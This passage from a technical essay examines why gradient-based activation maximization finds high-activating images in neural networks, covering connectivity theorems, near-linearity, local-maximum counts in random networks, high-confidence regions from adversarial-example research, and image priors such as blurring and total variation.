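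A connected region can contain dissimilar images. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein rotated one handwritten digit 1 to make two classes, one nearly upright and the other tilted by 15 to 20 degrees to either side. Their network had 784 inputs, 784 hidden units and full-rank weights, so by the theorem the left-tilted and right-tilted digits had to share one connected region. They found a path from a left-tilted digit to a right-tilted one that went through a slightly altered upright digit. At thousands of closely spaced points on this path, the network assigned the image to the tilted class with high confidence, though many of these images looked upright. The absence of poor local maxima therefore does not guarantee that a unit represents one recognisable pattern.

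Full-rank weights and layers of equal width do not guarantee a high activation, even when the image can grow without limit. A counterexample is σ(x₁) + σ(x₂ − 3x₁), where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sigmoid used in 2009. The widths are 2 and 2, and the weights have full rank. Ascent from (2, 0), where the activation is 0.88, keeps increasing x₁, which pushes the second term towards zero. The run never reaches a local maximum, but the activation only rises towards 1 and never exceeds it, whereas at (5, 25) it is 1.99.

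### The norm constraint brings local maxima back

Fixing the length of the image prevents such runaway ascent, but the theorems then no longer apply, because they all concern the whole space of inputs. On a sphere, the gradient at a local maximum can be nonzero as long as it points straight outwards, along x, and the product formula allows this.

Two inputs are enough to see the difference. On the unit circle, σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) has a single maximum of about 1.34 at 45 degrees, halfway between the axes. Now give both hidden units stronger weights and a negative bias:

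h(x) = σ(3x₁ − 5) + σ(3x₂ − 5).

This function still satisfies every condition for the nowhere-zero gradient and for the theorem on one hidden layer, but it has two maxima on the unit circle. Each is about 5 degrees from an axis and has an activation of about 0.127. Between them, the activation drops to 0.106 at 45 degrees. Runs from different starts would reach the same activation but could produce different images. Multiplying the second term by 0.8 changes the maxima to about 0.125 and 0.103, which makes the lower one a poor local maximum.

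The theorem still holds for this function because the path between the two peaks leaves the circle. The path runs straight from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and then to (0, 1), and the activation never falls below its initial value of 0.126. But the images along it have lengths of up to 1.41, so a search that rescales after every step cannot follow it.

The number of maxima also depends on the norm allowed for the images. On a circle of radius 5, the same function has only one maximum, of about 1.99 at 45 degrees. On the small circle, both hidden units operate in the lower tail of the logistic, where it curves upwards, so putting all the contrast into one input gives a higher activation than splitting it. On the large circle, an image can saturate one hidden unit and still have contrast left for the other. The number of maxima that Erhan and colleagues could find therefore depended on where their fixed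 norm placed the hidden units on their activation curves, and layer widths do not determine that position.

Limits on individual pixels can cause a similar problem. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, prove that when no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of a decision region is unbounded, for both ReLU and strictly monotonic activation functions. They also construct a ReLU network with two inputs whose decision region is disconnected inside a square. Keeping pixels between 0 and 1 confines the search to such a box, so it cannot follow paths that pass outside.

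### ReLU zeros and wide layers

ReLUs have zero slope for negative inputs, so the diagonal matrices in the gradient formula can contain zeros, and the product can vanish even when the layers are narrow and the weights have full rank. The theorem on connected regions also fails for ReLUs. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein give a counterexample that meets all their other conditions, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs. Ascent on the difference between its two outputs can get stuck. This difference is flat at about 0.71 wherever both inputs are negative. Along the line x₁ = 0, it falls from that value to −1.41 at x₂ = 3, then rises without limit as x₂ increases further. Ascent from (0.3, 0.3) decreases both inputs until it reaches the flat region and stops there, although higher values exist elsewhere. This does not contradict Johnson's theorem, which excludes isolated peaks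 but allows a plateau that stretches to infinity. The leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, satisfies the conditions of the connectedness theorem.

The condition on width is a greater obstacle for networks that process photographs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. A first convolutional layer with 64 channels at full resolution has 3,211,264 units, about 21 times as many, so the proofs do not apply even if the later layers are narrower. In experiments with two inputs and one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein found that two hidden units always gave connected regions, as the theorem guarantees, but one more unit was enough for training to produce disconnected ones. Regions can also be disconnected when the layers narrow and then widen again. They give an example with layers of 2, 1 and 2 units in which one class occupies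 two separate half-planes.

Wide networks may still avoid poor local maxima, but not because of narrowness. Training may shape the weights in a way that prevents poor maxima, or their many maxima may be nearly equal in height.

The 2009 networks were small enough that they could have met the condition on width, but Erhan and colleagues do not give the number of units in each layer. For the photographic patches, their figures show 144 units per layer, as many as a patch has pixels, so the condition holds only if every layer had exactly 144 units. For the digits, the figures show 36 units per layer, which is not enough to determine whether the condition holds.

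The failure on larger patches is also evidence against narrowness as the explanation. If the hidden layers stayed the same size, the network would have been narrower relative to its input and the theorems would have applied more easily, yet the runs stopped agreeing. Width could explain both results only if the first network had exactly 144 units in every layer and the second widened somewhere. Even then, either network could have had several peaks because the images had a fixed length.

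## Units that respond almost linearly along the ascent

The theorems on narrow layers don't cover wide networks, but ascent can still succeed in them if the activation is close to linear along the search path. The search then behaves much as it does for a first-layer unit, even if the function has many peaks and valleys elsewhere. Erhan and colleagues sketched a version of this idea for second-layer units. The general claim that trained networks behave almost linearly comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used it to explain why tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it.

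### The template behind a second-layer unit

Leave out the biases and write a second-layer unit as h(x) = vᵀσ(Wx), where the rows of W are the first-layer filters and v holds the unit's own weights. The input gradient, written as a row, is

vᵀ diag(σ′(Wx)) W.

The image affects this expression only through the slopes σ′(Wx). The slope of the logistic sigmoid is 0.25 at 0, 0.197 at ±1, and 0.018 at ±4. As long as the first-layer units receive small inputs, all the slopes are close to 0.25 and the gradient is close to ¼vᵀW. Here vᵀW is the sum of the first-layer filters, each multiplied by its weight to the unit. This sum is a fixed template, so the ascent moves towards the same image from every start. With more hidden layers, the template is the product of all the weight matrices.

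The approximation depends heavily on the size of the inputs. Suppose the filters have equal length and are at right angles to each other. If every first-layer input lies between −1 and 1, the gradient stays within about 7 degrees of the template. If the inputs range from −4 to 4, the angle can reach 60 degrees.

If the unit were exactly linear, activation maximization would return its template, scaled to the permitted length. Erhan and colleagues displayed the result of the ascent for second-layer units of the deep belief network next to an approximate template, the weighted sum of the 100 most strongly connected first-layer filters. The ascent gave sharper patterns, and the sum seemed to contain only parts of their features. Some of the difference may come from the omitted filters, but the difference suggests that the slopes changed during the ascent. A linear description fits units that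 resemble complex cells even less well. In the two-grating model of such a cell, replacing an image with its negative reverses the gradient, so no template is common to all starts.

### How small a turn is enough

Take a random image whose d pixel values are independent with mean zero, and any fixed template. The squared cosines between the image and d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. None of these directions is special on average, so the typical cosine with the template is 1/√d. That is 1/12 for a patch of 144 pixels, 1/28 for a digit image of 784, and about 1/388 for a colour photograph described by 150,528 numbers. (For starts with pixels between 0 and 1 and a template whose entries sum to zero, it is half as large.)

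The response of a linear unit is proportional to this cosine, so turning the image all the way to the template multiplies a typical positive response by 12, 28 or 388. A tenfold increase takes a much smaller turn, about 19 degrees with 784 pixels and 1.3 degrees with 150,528. A unit that is linear only near the start can therefore reach many times its initial activation before the linear approximation fails.

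Reaching the template itself still takes a turn of nearly 90 degrees. Linearity near the start can explain why the activation rises so easily, but it does not determine where the search ends if it runs until it converges.

### One step from noise

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the same arithmetic. If each of n pixels changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, a linear response changes by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The total grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. They argued that deep networks share this sensitivity because their designers keep them nearly linear to make training easier. ReLUs are linear on each side of zero, and practitioners tune sigmoid networks to stay away from the flat ends of the sigmoid.

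One of their experiments closely resembles activation maximization from random starts. They fed Gaussian noise to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and changed the noise by a single gradient step to increase the probability of a chosen class. After that step, the network was at least 50% confident in the chosen class 75.3% of the time, averaged over the classes. The success rate ranged from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

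Trucks are a better test than frogs, because the network already classified much of the noise as frogs. In a sample of 1,000 noise images, it confidently classified none as a truck, yet a single gradient step produced a truck classification every time. If the gradient had changed direction quickly, its initial direction would have been unreliable over a whole step. But this success does not prove that the function was linear, since a curved function can also rise along its initial gradient.

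The resulting images still looked like noise. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar problem in an exactly linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. They displayed the signs of its weights, which give the most effective perturbation when every pixel may change by the same amount, but a person could not readily see how this pattern related to 3s and 7s. So a template can be useful for classification, and easy for ascent to find, without being recognisable.

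### Theorems for random weights

For networks with random weights, near-linearity around a start is a theorem. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢψ(wᵢ·x),

with k hidden units and a nonlinear function ψ. The entries of each filter wᵢ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, each aᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has length √d. The proof for smooth ψ rests on three estimates, all of which hold with high probability:

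- The value f(x) is of order 1.
- The length of the gradient is also of order 1.
- Moving the input by a distance R changes the gradient by at most about R/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

The gradient therefore stays nearly constant for moves much shorter than √d, the length of the input. A step of constant length along the gradient, about 1/√d of the input's length, is enough to change the sign of f.

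An upward step works for the same reason. In wide ReLU networks, the typical size of f and the length of its gradient are both about 0.71, so a step of length 3 raises the activation by about 2.1, or three times its typical starting size. For an image with 150,528 inputs, that step is 0.8% of the image's length.

For smooth ψ, the theorem holds for any width that grows slower than exponentially with d. The ReLU version requires more hidden units than inputs, by a factor of order log²d, and also has an upper limit on width. The ReLU version therefore covers wide layers, which the theorems on narrow networks exclude. Bubeck and colleagues also tested 10,000 combinations of random networks and inputs for each network size. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a gradient step changed the sign in every case. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way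 once they were large enough.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) had already proved that small gradient steps succeed in random networks where each layer is smaller than the one before. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the single-step result to more general activation functions.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves a version for any fixed number of layers. The step is again of order 1/√d relative to the input, but the constant grows exponentially with depth. The radius of the region in which the function is nearly linear depends mostly on the width of the narrowest layer. The proof also requires enormous layers. With one hidden layer, a widest layer of about 22,000 units and an unspecified constant set to 1, the narrowest layer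 would need 10²⁴⁰ units. No real network meets this condition, so the evidence for networks of practical size comes from the experiments.

Depth can also remove the effect. Bartlett and colleagues show that if a random ReLU network has at least d³ very wide layers, its output is almost the same for every input of a given length. Ascent would then barely increase the output. For a digit image, d³ is about 482 million, far more layers than any network in use has.

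These theorems imply that a unit can reach a high activation without the image becoming recognisable. In a random network, ascent can multiply the activation many times over, but what it adds to the starting image is noise, as with a single random filter. Any recognisable pattern that ascent produces must therefore come from the trained weights or from something added to the search.

### Why nearly straight runs can still disagree

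The theorems allow runs from different starts to go in different directions, even if each run follows a nearly straight path at first. They describe the function only within a distance much smaller than √d of one start, while two independent starts of length √d, drawn from noise centred on zero, are about 1.4√d apart. Bubeck and colleagues warn that the function might be very complicated over distances of order √d.

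In wide random networks with one hidden layer, the cosine between the gradients at two perpendicular starts is the square of the activation function's average slope divided by its average squared slope. For sigmoids whose inputs have a typical size of 1, this is about 0.95, so all the runs begin in nearly the same direction. For ReLUs, half of the slopes are 0 and half are 1, so the cosine is only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees.

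In the ReLU case, all starts still share a template, because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 terms add up to a linear response to the template Σ aᵢwᵢ, and the |z|/2 terms add up to a sum of absolute values whose gradient depends on the start. Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along this template also changes the sign of f, whatever the input. But the gradient at each start is about 45 degrees away from the template.

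Adding layers weakens the agreement between the two gradients. In a wide random ReLU network, each hidden layer multiplies their cosine by 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians between the signals that the two images send into that layer. If the starting images are perpendicular, the cosine is 0.5 with one hidden layer, 0.30 with two and 0.20 with three. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) also reports that the correlation between gradients in random feedforward networks decays exponentially with depth. The decay is much slower in residual networks, where layers add their output to their input.

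The starting images used in 2009 made agreement easier. Two of them were typically 41 degrees apart, and for that angle the same calculation gives cosines of 0.77, 0.61 and 0.49. First-layer units receive similar inputs from all such starts, so their slopes are also similar, even if some units are saturated. Sigmoids, few layers and similar starts together are therefore the most favourable case for a common template. But the trained weights of 2009 were not random, so these figures only indicate what the architecture and the starts could contribute to the agreement.

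Dimension alone does not explain why the runs stopped agreeing on larger patches. The theorems imply that more pixels should make the relative step smaller and the gradient more constant, so the runs should have kept agreeing. The linear explanation is consistent with this result only if training on larger patches made the units less linear, which Erhan and colleagues did not measure.

### How fast the gradient turns after training

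Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain nearly linear after training. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) provides evidence that they do not. A ReLU network is exactly linear on each of many small regions, and the paper's algorithm finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region to the next. For three CIFAR-10 networks, the line from a black image to a photograph crossed an average of about 2,600 to 14,000 regions, depending on the network.

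Many small regions could still have nearly the same gradient, so the paper also compared gradients along the line from a test image to a version changed by one step along the sign of the gradient. The average error of the starting gradient was more than 250%. This is strong evidence that the function is not linear along that line, but weaker evidence that ascent is difficult. A gradient that became 3.5 times as long without turning would also differ from the original by 250%, and ascent would continue in a straight line.

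The cosine between the gradients at successive steps measures how closely their directions agree, regardless of their lengths. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, calculated it for attacks that use gradient ascent to increase a classifier's error, starting near a photograph and staying close to it. The experiment recorded 20 steps for each of 3,000 images of clothing, in small networks with two convolutional layers. The cosines followed similar patterns in networks trained to resist such attacks, although some of these networks resisted much better than others. The steadiness of the gradient's direction was therefore a poor predictor of how easily ascent could fool these networks.

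Cosines between successive gradients also don't measure how far the gradient turns overall. A cosine of 0.8 is a turn of 37 degrees per step. If every gradient were the same template plus fresh noise, the cosine between the first gradient and any later one would also be 0.8, and the run would make steady progress towards the template. If each turn were in a new, unrelated direction, the cosine with the first gradient would fall to about 0.11 after ten steps. Comparing each gradient with the first one, and with gradients from other random starts, would distinguish these cases. Durgule compared only successive gradients, and they were gradients of a classifier's error rather than of a single unit's activation.

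Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, provide some evidence that a stable gradient matters for ascent. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a class and receives a reward if the guess is right. The gradients of these networks were shorter and much less stable in direction than those of ordinarily trained networks. After an attack by repeated gradient steps, a six-layer network trained this way for CIFAR-10 still classified 56% of images correctly, compared with 5% for an ordinarily trained one. Images altered to fool an ordinarily trained network often fooled the reinforcement-trained one too, so inputs with a high error did exist close to the photographs, but ascent on the network's own gradient usually failed to find them. Because the gradients were also shorter, the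 experiment does not show how much of this failure was due to their unstable direction.

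## Many local maxima of nearly equal height

A deep unit may have an enormous number of local maxima, most of them about equally high, so runs from almost any start reach a good one, even if they turn in different directions. This explanation needs neither a dominant basin nor narrow layers, but it has to account for both why runs reach similar heights and why those heights are close to the best possible.

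### A unit with 2⁷⁸⁴ maxima

A function from Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, shows how easily equal heights can arise. It uses the leaky ReLU, written LReLU, with a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs. Pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and each pixel x contributes

g(x) = LReLU(x) + LReLU(−0.2x).

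For positive x this equals x − 0.02x = 0.98x. For negative x it equals 0.1x − 0.2x = −0.1x, which is also positive. Ascent therefore pushes a positive pixel up to white, where it contributes 0.98, and a negative pixel down to black, where it contributes only 0.10.

Now take an image of 784 pixels and let the activation be the average of their contributions. Every image in which each pixel is black or white is a local maximum, because any small permitted change lowers the activation. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ such images, or about 10²³⁶.

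If the starting pixels are uniform between −1 and 1, about half of them end up white and the rest black, and the average final activation is 0.54. A single pixel's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.44, and averaging over 784 independent pixels reduces this to 0.44/28, or about 0.016. Nearly all runs therefore finish between 0.49 and 0.59, although the all-white image has an activation of 0.98. The best of nine runs would typically reach 0.56. The nine images would be unrelated patterns of black and white specks, but their activations would be so close together that an experimenter could easily conclude that the search had found the maximum.

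These maxima remain if we fix the length of the image instead of the range of its pixels. Each combination of signs still has its own local maximum on the sphere, and a typical run reaches about 71% of the best activation. Linse and colleagues devised the function to show that activation maximization can miss the best image. They also found that a modified gradient reached higher activations than plain ascent in a trained network.

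With the same function, a different range of starting pixels can make every run end at the same image. If all starting pixels lie between 0 and 1, every run ends at the white image, which is the global maximum. If they all lie between −1 and 0, every run ends at the black image, which has the lowest activation of all the local maxima.

Runs can also produce similar images without ending at the same maximum. If the low point of each pixel's contribution moves from 0 to −0.9 while the values at black and white stay the same, there are still 2⁷⁸⁴ local maxima, but 95% of pixels from uniform starts turn white. The average activation rises to 0.94, close to the best possible 0.98. Two runs agree on about 90% of their pixels, and both images would look white with a few black specks. The chance that they end at the same maximum is about 1 in 10³⁴. In this case the many-maxima explanation accounts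 for both the high activations and the similar images, because the better maxima have larger basins.

Real units respond to combinations of pixels, but the total activation of a channel in a convolutional network is close to a sum over separate parts of the image, because neurons that are far apart depend on different parts. If 100 such parts each had two local maxima, the whole image would have 2¹⁰⁰. The average activation would vary little between runs because it combines 100 separate outcomes, and the resulting images could have the same texture in different arrangements. This argument is much weaker for a single neuron, whose response need not be such a sum.

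If the many-maxima explanation is right, the 2009 search should have found different images with nearly equal activations on the 20 × 20 patches, where it stopped converging to a single optimum. Erhan and colleagues did not report the activations, so we can't check this.

### Counting maxima in random networks

The pixel function was built to have many maxima. To find out whether deep networks have many without being designed to, *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, 2025) calculates the expected number of critical points in networks with random weights. The networks are fully connected, with infinitely wide layers, and their inputs lie on a sphere of dimension d, one less than the number of pixels. The paper counts maxima, minima and each type of saddle separately.

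In such a network, the activation behaves like a random function with a Gaussian distribution, and a function of one variable, the covariance map κ, determines its statistics. If u is the cosine of the angle between two images, κ(u) is the correlation between their activations above one hidden layer, taken over random draws of the weights. Apart from scaling and biases, it is

κ(u) = E[σ(Z₁)σ(uZ₁ + √(1 − u²)Z₂)],

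where E means the average, σ is the nonlinear function, and Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The scaling makes κ(1) equal to 1, since identical images have identical activations. For L hidden layers, one applies κ L times in a row.

The slope κ′(1) measures how fast a layer separates two almost identical images. If it is 1.1, each layer increases the squared distance between their representations by 10%. Di Lillo's theorem distinguishes three cases as the depth L grows while d stays fixed:

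- If κ′(1) < 1, the expected number of critical points of each type approaches a constant.
- If κ′(1) = 1, it grows in proportion to L^(d/2).
- If κ′(1) > 1, it grows in proportion to κ′(1)^(Ld/2).

The exponential growth occurs because each layer narrows the bumps in the activation. A layer that stretches small distances by a factor of √κ′(1) makes the bumps narrower by the same factor, so κ′(1)^(d/2) times as many fit on a d-dimensional sphere. For 784 pixels, d is 783, so with κ′(1) = 1.1 each added layer multiplies the expected count by 1.1^391.5, or about 10¹⁶. Even with κ′(1) = 1, doubling the depth multiplies it by about 10¹¹⁸.

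These growth rates describe very deep networks and don't give the number of maxima in a network with two or three hidden layers. Di Lillo's simulations include shallow networks, but only on an ordinary sphere, where each input has three coordinates. Networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 tanh units had about 1.6 local maxima on average.

The theorem excludes the ReLU because the resulting random function is not smooth enough. Di Lillo therefore counted maxima numerically on grids of increasing resolution. As the grid went from 768 points to about 3.1 million, the average count rose from 3 to 93 for ReLU networks but stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 for tanh. Di Lillo conjectures that ReLU networks may have infinitely many maxima. This can hold only in the limit of infinite width, since a finite ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions and so has finitely many isolated maxima.

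The number of maxima is not enough to infer their heights or the sizes of their basins. The two versions of the pixel function have the same number of maxima at the same heights, yet typical runs score 0.54 in one and 0.94 in the other. A unit could have 10¹⁶ local maxima whose basins together contain fewer starts than the basin of a single other maximum.

A second theorem in the same paper counts only the critical points above a chosen activation u. If κ′(1) is 1 or less, then in the limit the expected number above u is the expected total multiplied by the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds u. This expectation averages over many networks, so it does not imply that the maxima of a single network are spread over all heights. Under the same condition, applying κ repeatedly moves every correlation towards 1, so a single very deep network gives nearly the same activation for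 all images. At κ′(1) = 1, such a network has a great many maxima of nearly equal height, but the whole function is nearly flat, so climbing to one barely raises the activation.

The case κ′(1) > 1 supports the explanation better. At a local maximum on the sphere, the activation must curve downward in all 783 directions. In a random function, the curvature varies widely between directions, so it is negative in all of them only where the average curvature is strongly negative, which mostly happens where the activation is high. By a rough calculation from the formula behind Di Lillo's second theorem, typical local maxima of a deep network with κ′(1) = 1.1 and κ″(1) = 1 lie about 19 standard deviations above the mean activation and differ from one another by less than one standard deviation.

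So in a smooth, wide and deep random network, almost any local maximum is quite plausibly high compared with the activation for a random image. But the calculation describes typical maxima, and the best could be much higher. It also doesn't determine which maxima ascent reaches, or give any reason to expect the images to look alike.

### How large the high-confidence regions are

If most endpoints are good enough, we can ask how much of the input space is good enough without finding the peaks. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, did this for classifiers by restricting the search to random slices of the input space. They started from a training image of one class, chose k random directions, and used gradient steps along only those directions to raise the probability of a different class. They repeated this ten times for each k, with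 new directions and a new image, and recorded the highest probability reached.

The method relies on the fact that, in a space of D dimensions, a random slice of dimension k usually meets a flat set of dimension m if k + m is at least D. In three-dimensional space, for example, a line usually meets a plane, since their dimensions add up to 3, but usually misses another line. So if slices start to reach the target class at dimension k, the class region behaves like a set of dimension D − k.

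For a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, every class region had an effective dimension above 3,000. Fewer than 72 random directions were therefore enough to reach a 50% probability for the chosen class. This helps explain why a search that can use all 3,072 directions so rarely fails.

Effective dimension measures how large the region looks from the starting image. It differs from ordinary dimension, which is 3,072 for any region with some thickness. For a ball, an effective dimension of 3,000 would mean that the starting image lies outside the surface by only about 1% of the radius. The measurement shows that a confidently classified image is easy to reach from almost any photograph, but it doesn't show how many separate peaks the region contains.

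The size of these regions, and therefore how easy they are to find, depends on what the network learned as well as on its architecture. Fort and colleagues found that the effective dimension fell when they trained on randomly shuffled labels, and rose with the network's width and the number of training images.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ran an experiment closer to activation maximization. They started from noise, drawing each pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1, and followed the gradient of a class's log-probability. They kept the values in that range and stopped when the network gave the class a probability above 90%. They then used the participation ratio to measure how many directions the final images varied in. This ratio is the square of the sum of the variances along the images' principal axes, divided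 by the sum of the squared variances. It equals 1 if the images differ along a single direction and 3,072 if they vary equally in all directions.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the final images had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the photographs of a class. The high ratio may come from the starting noise, which already has a participation ratio of 3,072. If each run changed its noise only slightly before it passed the threshold, the final images would keep nearly all of that spread. The calculation also subtracts the average image first, so if every run added the same template to different noise, the template would disappear and the ratio would stay just as high. The result is good evidence that confident images lie close to almost any noise image, but weak evidence about whether the runs found similar solutions or thousands of unrelated ones.

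Salvatore and colleagues also used a stricter target, a match score of 0.6, with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Photographs typically score about 0.3 with short captions such as "an image of a cat". The final images still had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528. The regions for a caption of random letters were as large as those for meaningful captions, so a large region does not show that a unit represents anything recognisable.

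All these experiments measure the probability that a classifier assigns to a class, whereas activation maximization usually maximizes the class's activation before it is converted to a probability. Probability saturates as that activation grows. With two classes, if one class's activation exceeds the other's by 7, its probability is 0.999, and if it exceeds the other's by 20, its probability differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. A region of high confidence can therefore contain activation peaks of very different heights.

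### Whether the regions are connected

Endpoints that look like separate maxima may belong to one region where the response stays high. As with narrow networks, there would be no isolated poor maxima if the inputs above each response level formed one connected region. No one has proved that they do in wide trained networks, but researchers have searched for high-response paths between particular images.

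Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, started from a photograph that a network classified correctly and changed it step by step towards a photograph of another class. At each step they removed the part of the change along the gradient, to keep the network's confidence nearly constant, and added a small step to correct any drop. After 400 steps, a picture of a goose looked almost the same as a picture of a Scottish terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose with very high confidence.

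The straight line between the original and the final image also stayed inside the region. For about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each, the average confidence along these lines was 0.96 in a normally trained ResNet-50. But over the triangles formed by the original and two final images, it was only 0.56. The region is therefore connected but far from convex, like a star with long arms that reach from one photograph towards many others and gaps between the arms.

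Ordinary gradient ascent reaches images that such high-confidence straight lines do not connect. Balasubramanian and colleagues also used ascent to alter photographs of one class slightly until the network assigned them to a second class. They then drew a line from each altered photograph to a genuine photograph of the second class. Over 1,000 pairs, the network's median confidence in the second class was high at both ends of the line but fell almost to zero in between.

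A bent path can often avoid this valley. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) took two images that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, assigned to the same class with very high confidence. They found the point of highest classification loss on the straight line between the images. Then they lowered the loss there with gradient steps at right angles to the line, and joined the new point to both images. For two real photographs, this usually kept the loss along the path below 0.001 (a confidence above 0.999). The largest pixel change at the middle point was only 1 to 5% of the largest pixel value in the image.

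When one of the images came from ascent on a photograph of another class, the valley was deeper and they had to repeat the procedure on each half of the path. Across 5,000 pairs of each kind, the median loss at the worst point of the straight line was 1.79 (about 17% confidence) for two photographs and 5.99 (about 0.25% confidence) when one image came from ascent.

Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that any two inputs with the same prediction are connected in this way even in networks with random weights. Their argument draws on percolation theory, which studies when randomly chosen sites on a grid join into one large cluster. In a grid of many dimensions, each site has so many neighbours that choosing even a small fraction of the sites is enough to form such a cluster. However, a network's values at neighbouring images are not independent, and the paper only sketches a proof.

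Given these paths, ascent is unlikely to end in a small, isolated region of high confidence. The activation could still have many peaks, and their heights could differ. Because probability saturates, the activation can rise and fall a lot along a path even if confidence stays at 0.999 throughout. The experiments also tested only pairs of images at high confidence, so they did not test for poor local maxima, which would lie at lower confidence.

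### Why results about training do not transfer

Networks trained from different initial weights often reach nearly the same loss. Well-known research on training argues that poor local minima are rare compared with saddles, and that most minima have similar loss. These results treat the loss as a function of the weights, with the data fixed. Activation maximization searches the space of images, so separate evidence is needed to show that its local maxima have similar heights.

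Some of the reasons that optimization works well in the space of weights don't apply in the space of images. Linse and colleagues point out that thousands or millions of training examples shape the loss during training, whereas activation maximization has one image and one fixed set of weights. Swapping two pixels of an image also usually changes the activation, but swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Because of this symmetry, a layer of 144 units gives every minimum more than 10²⁴⁹ arrangements with exactly the same loss, or fewer if some coincide.

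Designers can also make training easier by adding units, since the extra weights create new paths between solutions. Vrabel and colleagues cite a result that one additional neuron per layer can connect previously separate minima. Adding neurons doesn't help activation maximization in this way, because it changes the function being maximized but not the number of pixels.

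## How image priors and the choice of gradient step select the pattern

The explanations so far cover how high an activation the ascent reaches and whether its runs agree, but not why people can recognise anything in the resulting images. Plain ascent in large networks produces speckle, so the quality of recognisable images may come mostly from what researchers add to the search. On this view, a unit responds strongly to a huge range of images, nearly all of them speckle, and the image prior or the form of the gradient step determines which of them the search finds.

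### Where the speckle comes from

The speckle consists of high-frequency patterns, which change from light to dark within a few pixels. In the GoogLeNet examples in *Feature Visualization*, longer runs tend to add some of what the unit genuinely detects, but the speckle still dominates. *Feature Visualization* does not fully explain these patterns, but traces them partly to strided convolutions and pooling, two common components of convolutional networks.

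A strided convolution moves its filter by more than one pixel at a time. When a filter three pixels wide moves by two, every second pixel along a row falls under two positions of the filter, and the pixels between them fall under one. In two dimensions, a pixel falls under one, two or four positions. If every position passes back the same gradient, some pixels receive four times as much as their diagonal neighbours. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, passes the gradient back to that value alone. Each step of the ascent adds the resulting uneven grid to the image.

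Fine patterns also outnumber coarse ones. The Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, or components, each with its own frequency, direction, strength (magnitude) and position (phase). A grey-scale image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 components, and fewer than 2% of them vary more slowly than one cycle per 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically. A gradient spread evenly over all components would therefore put more than 98% of its squared length into finer detail. In photographs, a component's energy is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its frequency, so, excluding average brightness, the coarse components hold about 60% of the energy.

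In 2009, Erhan and colleagues found clear patterns while constraining little more than the image's norm. It may have helped that their networks had no strides or pooling and that their images were at most 28 pixels wide.

### Penalties and random shifts

By 2015, researchers had begun to correct the image during the search. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, followed each gradient step with an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular:

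x ← r(x + η∇h(x)).

L2 decay multiplies every pixel by 1 − θ, where θ is a small number. For a first-layer unit with filter w and step size η, the search settles where the decay cancels the gradient step, at x = η((1 − θ)/θ)w. The image is still a scaled copy of the filter, and decay only limits its length.

Blurring the image after each gradient step changes the pattern. The blur multiplies each Fourier component by a factor g, which is close to 1 for coarse waves and smaller for fine ones. With step size η, each component settles at ηg/(1 − g) times its value in the filter. If g is 0.99 for a coarse wave and 0.5 for a fine one, the multipliers are 99η and η. If the filter contained both waves in equal strength, the image would settle with 99 times as much of the coarse one, and running the search longer would not change that ratio.

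Explicit penalties work similarly. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) uses total variation, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. If the differences are squared, a sharp edge of height 10 adds 100 to the penalty, while a ramp that climbs the same height in ten equal steps adds 10, so the penalty suppresses real edges along with the speckle. Without squaring, both add 10, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this setting left spikes in an image they reconstructed from a layer's activations.

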